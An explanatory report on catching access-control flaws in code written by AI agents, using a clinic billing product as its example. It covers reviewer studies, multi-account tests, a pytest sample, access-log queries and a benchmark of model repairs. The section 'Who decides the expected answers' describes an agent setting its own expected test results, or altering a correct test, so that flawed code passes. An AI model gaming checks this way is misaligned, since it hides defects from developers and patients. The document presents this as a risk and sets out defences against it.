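Experiments give less reason for confidence. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it labelled as AI-generated. The practitioners looked at the labelled code for longer, by up to 60% when it was complex, but their eye movements showed no sign of a more thorough reading. The study didn't measure how many faults they found. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), a label disclosing AI use did not bias reviewers' ratings, but the author's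 stated seniority did.

Developers can also be too confident in code they write with AI help. In an often-cited Stanford experiment, published by Perry and colleagues in 2023, 47 people did security-related programming tasks. According to Rahman and colleagues, those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure. The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because it tested an early assistant and studied people writing code rather than reviewing it. Engineers in a more recent study by Bappy and colleagues were warier, mostly rating their trust in AI at 4 to 7 out of 10, but most still missed the unstated security problems.

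Whether reviewers catch mistakes may depend more on how complex the code is than on who wrote it. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept changes to code. Labelling a change as AI-written had no clear effect, but developers accepted more incorrect changes when the code was complex. Agents' changes also take more effort to review. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code needed 11.8% more rounds of review.

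Extra scrutiny may also go to the wrong changes. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identified 1,293 agent-written pull requests about security by searching titles and descriptions for security terms. Reviewers took longer over these pull requests and merged a smaller share of them than of other agent changes. The search would miss a change called "Let patients download invoices as PDFs".

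The agent is unlikely to ask who should have access. In the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of turns. The clinic company could therefore require every pull request that adds or changes an endpoint to state who may call it, for which records, and which line enforces this. The agent could not meet this requirement for the PDF endpoint, because the code has no line that compares patients.

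### Testing with several accounts

A test can settle the matter without anyone having to spot a missing line. The tester sends the same request from several accounts and compares each answer with the company's access policy. Four callers cover the most important cases: the owner, meaning the person entitled to the record or action; someone else at the same clinic; a user of another clinic; and someone who hasn't logged in. These are the expected answers for some of the clinic product's endpoints, using records from clinic 7:

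| Request | Owner | Someone else at clinic 7 | User at clinic 12 | No login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Download invoice 1042 as a PDF | Its patient gets the PDF | Another patient is refused | A patient is refused | Refused |
| Read invoice 1042 | A receptionist gets the invoice | A physiotherapist is refused | A receptionist is refused | Refused |
| Refund invoice 1042 | The practice manager issues the refund | A receptionist is refused | A practice manager is refused | Refused |
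| Read a clinical note | The treating physiotherapist gets the note | Another physiotherapist is refused | A physiotherapist is refused | Refused |
| Search patients for "Kowalski" | A receptionist gets clinic 7's Kowalskis | A second receptionist gets the same list | A receptionist gets only clinic 12's Kowalskis | Refused |

The agent's PDF endpoint responds correctly to three of the four callers in its row and fails only when another patient at clinic 7 requests the invoice. A test that used one account from each clinic would miss this failure.

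For a product with 220 endpoints, the full table needs 880 requests. At a tenth of a second each, they take about a minute and a half, so the company can run them on every change. Deciding what the 880 answers should be takes much longer, but most follow a default. Nearly every request without a login should fail, as should nearly every request for another clinic's record. People mainly have to think about the 220 answers in the "someone else at clinic 7" column.

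This is a minimum. Testing all four of the clinic's roles at two clinics, plus a caller with no login, would take 1,980 requests. Some flaws appear only in particular cases, such as a batch download where just one of the ten invoices belongs to someone else. Duarte and colleagues point out that this kind of testing needs a running copy of the application, an account for every role and a way to put the application into the state where each check applies.

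The test also needs a reliable way to recognise a leak. The status code that a server returns with each response isn't enough, because a server can report success and send an error page. Liu and colleagues put a unique, unguessable piece of text in the protected record and then search the response for it. In the clinic product, the test could look like this:

```python
MARKER = "kx81-qv47-zt02"  # stored in invoice 1042

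@pytest.mark.parametrize("caller, allowed", [
    ("receptionist_clinic_7", True),
    ("physiotherapist_clinic_7", False),
    ("receptionist_clinic_12", False),
    ("no_login", False),
])
def test_read_invoice(clients, caller, allowed):
    reply = clients[caller].get("/api/invoices/1042")
    assert (MARKER in reply.text) == allowed
```

For a PDF, the test has to extract the text first. For a refund or a deletion, it should check the database, because the response may not show whether anything changed. Each test should create the data it needs and restore the original state afterwards, or one test's refund could change the result of the next. The tests must include the first case, in which the receptionist does get the invoice, because otherwise an endpoint that refused everybody would pass.

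### Who decides the expected answers

An agent can easily write the code that sends 880 requests, but it shouldn't decide the correct responses for its own endpoints. If the agent that wrote the PDF endpoint also fills in the table of expected responses, it may apply the staff rule to patients again and record that any user at clinic 7 can download the invoice. The test would then pass, and the mistake would look intentional. A different agent might do better, but it could make the same inference from the same code.

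The expected answers should instead come from the access policy, in a file that an agent can't change without a named developer's approval. The approval requirement also stops an agent from changing a correct test just to clear an error. A short program can compare the file with the framework's list of endpoints and block the release if any endpoint has no row in it. A single request without a login would have revealed the missing check at the Spanish bank EVO Banco.

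### Letting a model repair the flaw

When a test fails, the developer will probably ask an agent to fix the endpoint. Liu and colleagues tested how well models repair 46 published access flaws in six web applications, including OpenEMR, which manages medical records. Each model received a description of the flaw and how to exploit it. A repair counted only if it blocked the attack and legitimate users could still do their work.

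| How the model worked | Flaws repaired |
|---|---|
| One answer, given only the files that the official fix had changed (average of eight models) | 37.7% |
| As above, with a chance to correct patches that could not be applied | 51.2% |
| As above, but free to choose files from the whole project | 66.0% |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | 76.8% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8 | 79.0% |

Many of the single answers failed for a trivial reason, such as a wrong line count that prevented the patch from being applied. Seeing the rest of the project mattered more for getting the access rule right. In one case, a model that couldn't see the relevant file checked whether an account was marked `disabled`, but the application stored this in a field called `active`, so the check did nothing.

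Of the patches that could be applied, 810 failed a test. In 588 of these, the feature still worked but the patch did not stop the attack. Another 169 blocked the attack but also locked out legitimate users, and 53 locked out legitimate users without stopping the attack. The most common underlying problem was a wrong or incomplete access rule. Models put the check in the wrong place much less often.

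The agents' repair success rates of nearly 80% may be optimistic for the clinic company, because the models had information on how to exploit each flaw and many of the official fixes were old enough to have been in their training data. Even at these rates, more than one repair in five fails, so the developer should rerun the whole row of the test table after each fix.

### When the official fix was worse

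The applications' maintainers also made mistakes. Liu and colleagues found defects in six of the 46 official patches, and for each of those six, at least one model had produced a better repair. That result is less impressive given that the experiment included 78 attempts at each flaw and only one had to be good.

Two of the defects in OpenEMR blocked legitimate users. One patch was meant to stop patients from opening other people's appointments. It looked up the requested appointment's position in the patient's own list, but treated position 0, the first in the list, as "not found", so patients couldn't open their first appointment. The mistake lasted nearly two years. The other patch used the wrong internal name for the permission to handle prescriptions, so doctors could no longer write prescriptions. The maintainers fixed that one a day after a user reported it.

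Three patches for the note-taking application Usememos failed to block the attack they were written for. In Apache InLong, a data-integration system, the official patch protected the reported endpoints. But a closely related function, which deletes all of a group's data sources at once, lacked the same check, and nobody noticed for more than three years. Several models added the check to that function too, although their instructions didn't mention it. When the clinic company repairs one invoice endpoint, it should therefore test every other endpoint that handles invoices.

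### Access logs and alerts after release

Some flaws will get past every check and reach customers. Exploiting one looks like ordinary use, so error monitoring won't detect it. The company needs a log that records, for each access, the caller's account and clinic, the record's number and the clinic that owns the record. It can then search for accesses across clinics:

```sql
SELECT time, user_id, record_id
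FROM access_log
WHERE user_clinic <> record_clinic;
```

This should find nobody except the company's own support staff. The owner's clinic has to come from the stored record. The logging code has to sit where every response passes through it, because an endpoint that bypasses the data layer may otherwise bypass the log too.

This search would not detect the PDF flaw, because both patients belong to clinic 7. For patients' accounts, the search has to compare patient numbers instead. For staff accounts, the log may not show whether a receptionist had a good reason to open a particular record.

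An alert on unusual volume would have gone off during the EVO Banco attack even with a generous limit, but someone who reads 20 invoices a day shows much the same activity as a busy receptionist. The company can also adapt the marker from the tests by adding an invented patient to each clinic and raising an alert whenever anyone opens that record. A script that tries every number will eventually open it, but a person who looks up one neighbour probably won't.

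The company also has to decide how long to keep the log. The flaw at the Swedish insurer Trygg-Hansa lasted more than two years, and a log that goes back 90 days would have covered only the end of it. A longer log contains more personal data to protect, so it should identify records by number and leave out names and diagnoses. If the log is complete, the company can tell each clinic which patients' records someone opened; otherwise, the clinics may have to assume that every record accessible through the faulty endpoint was exposed.
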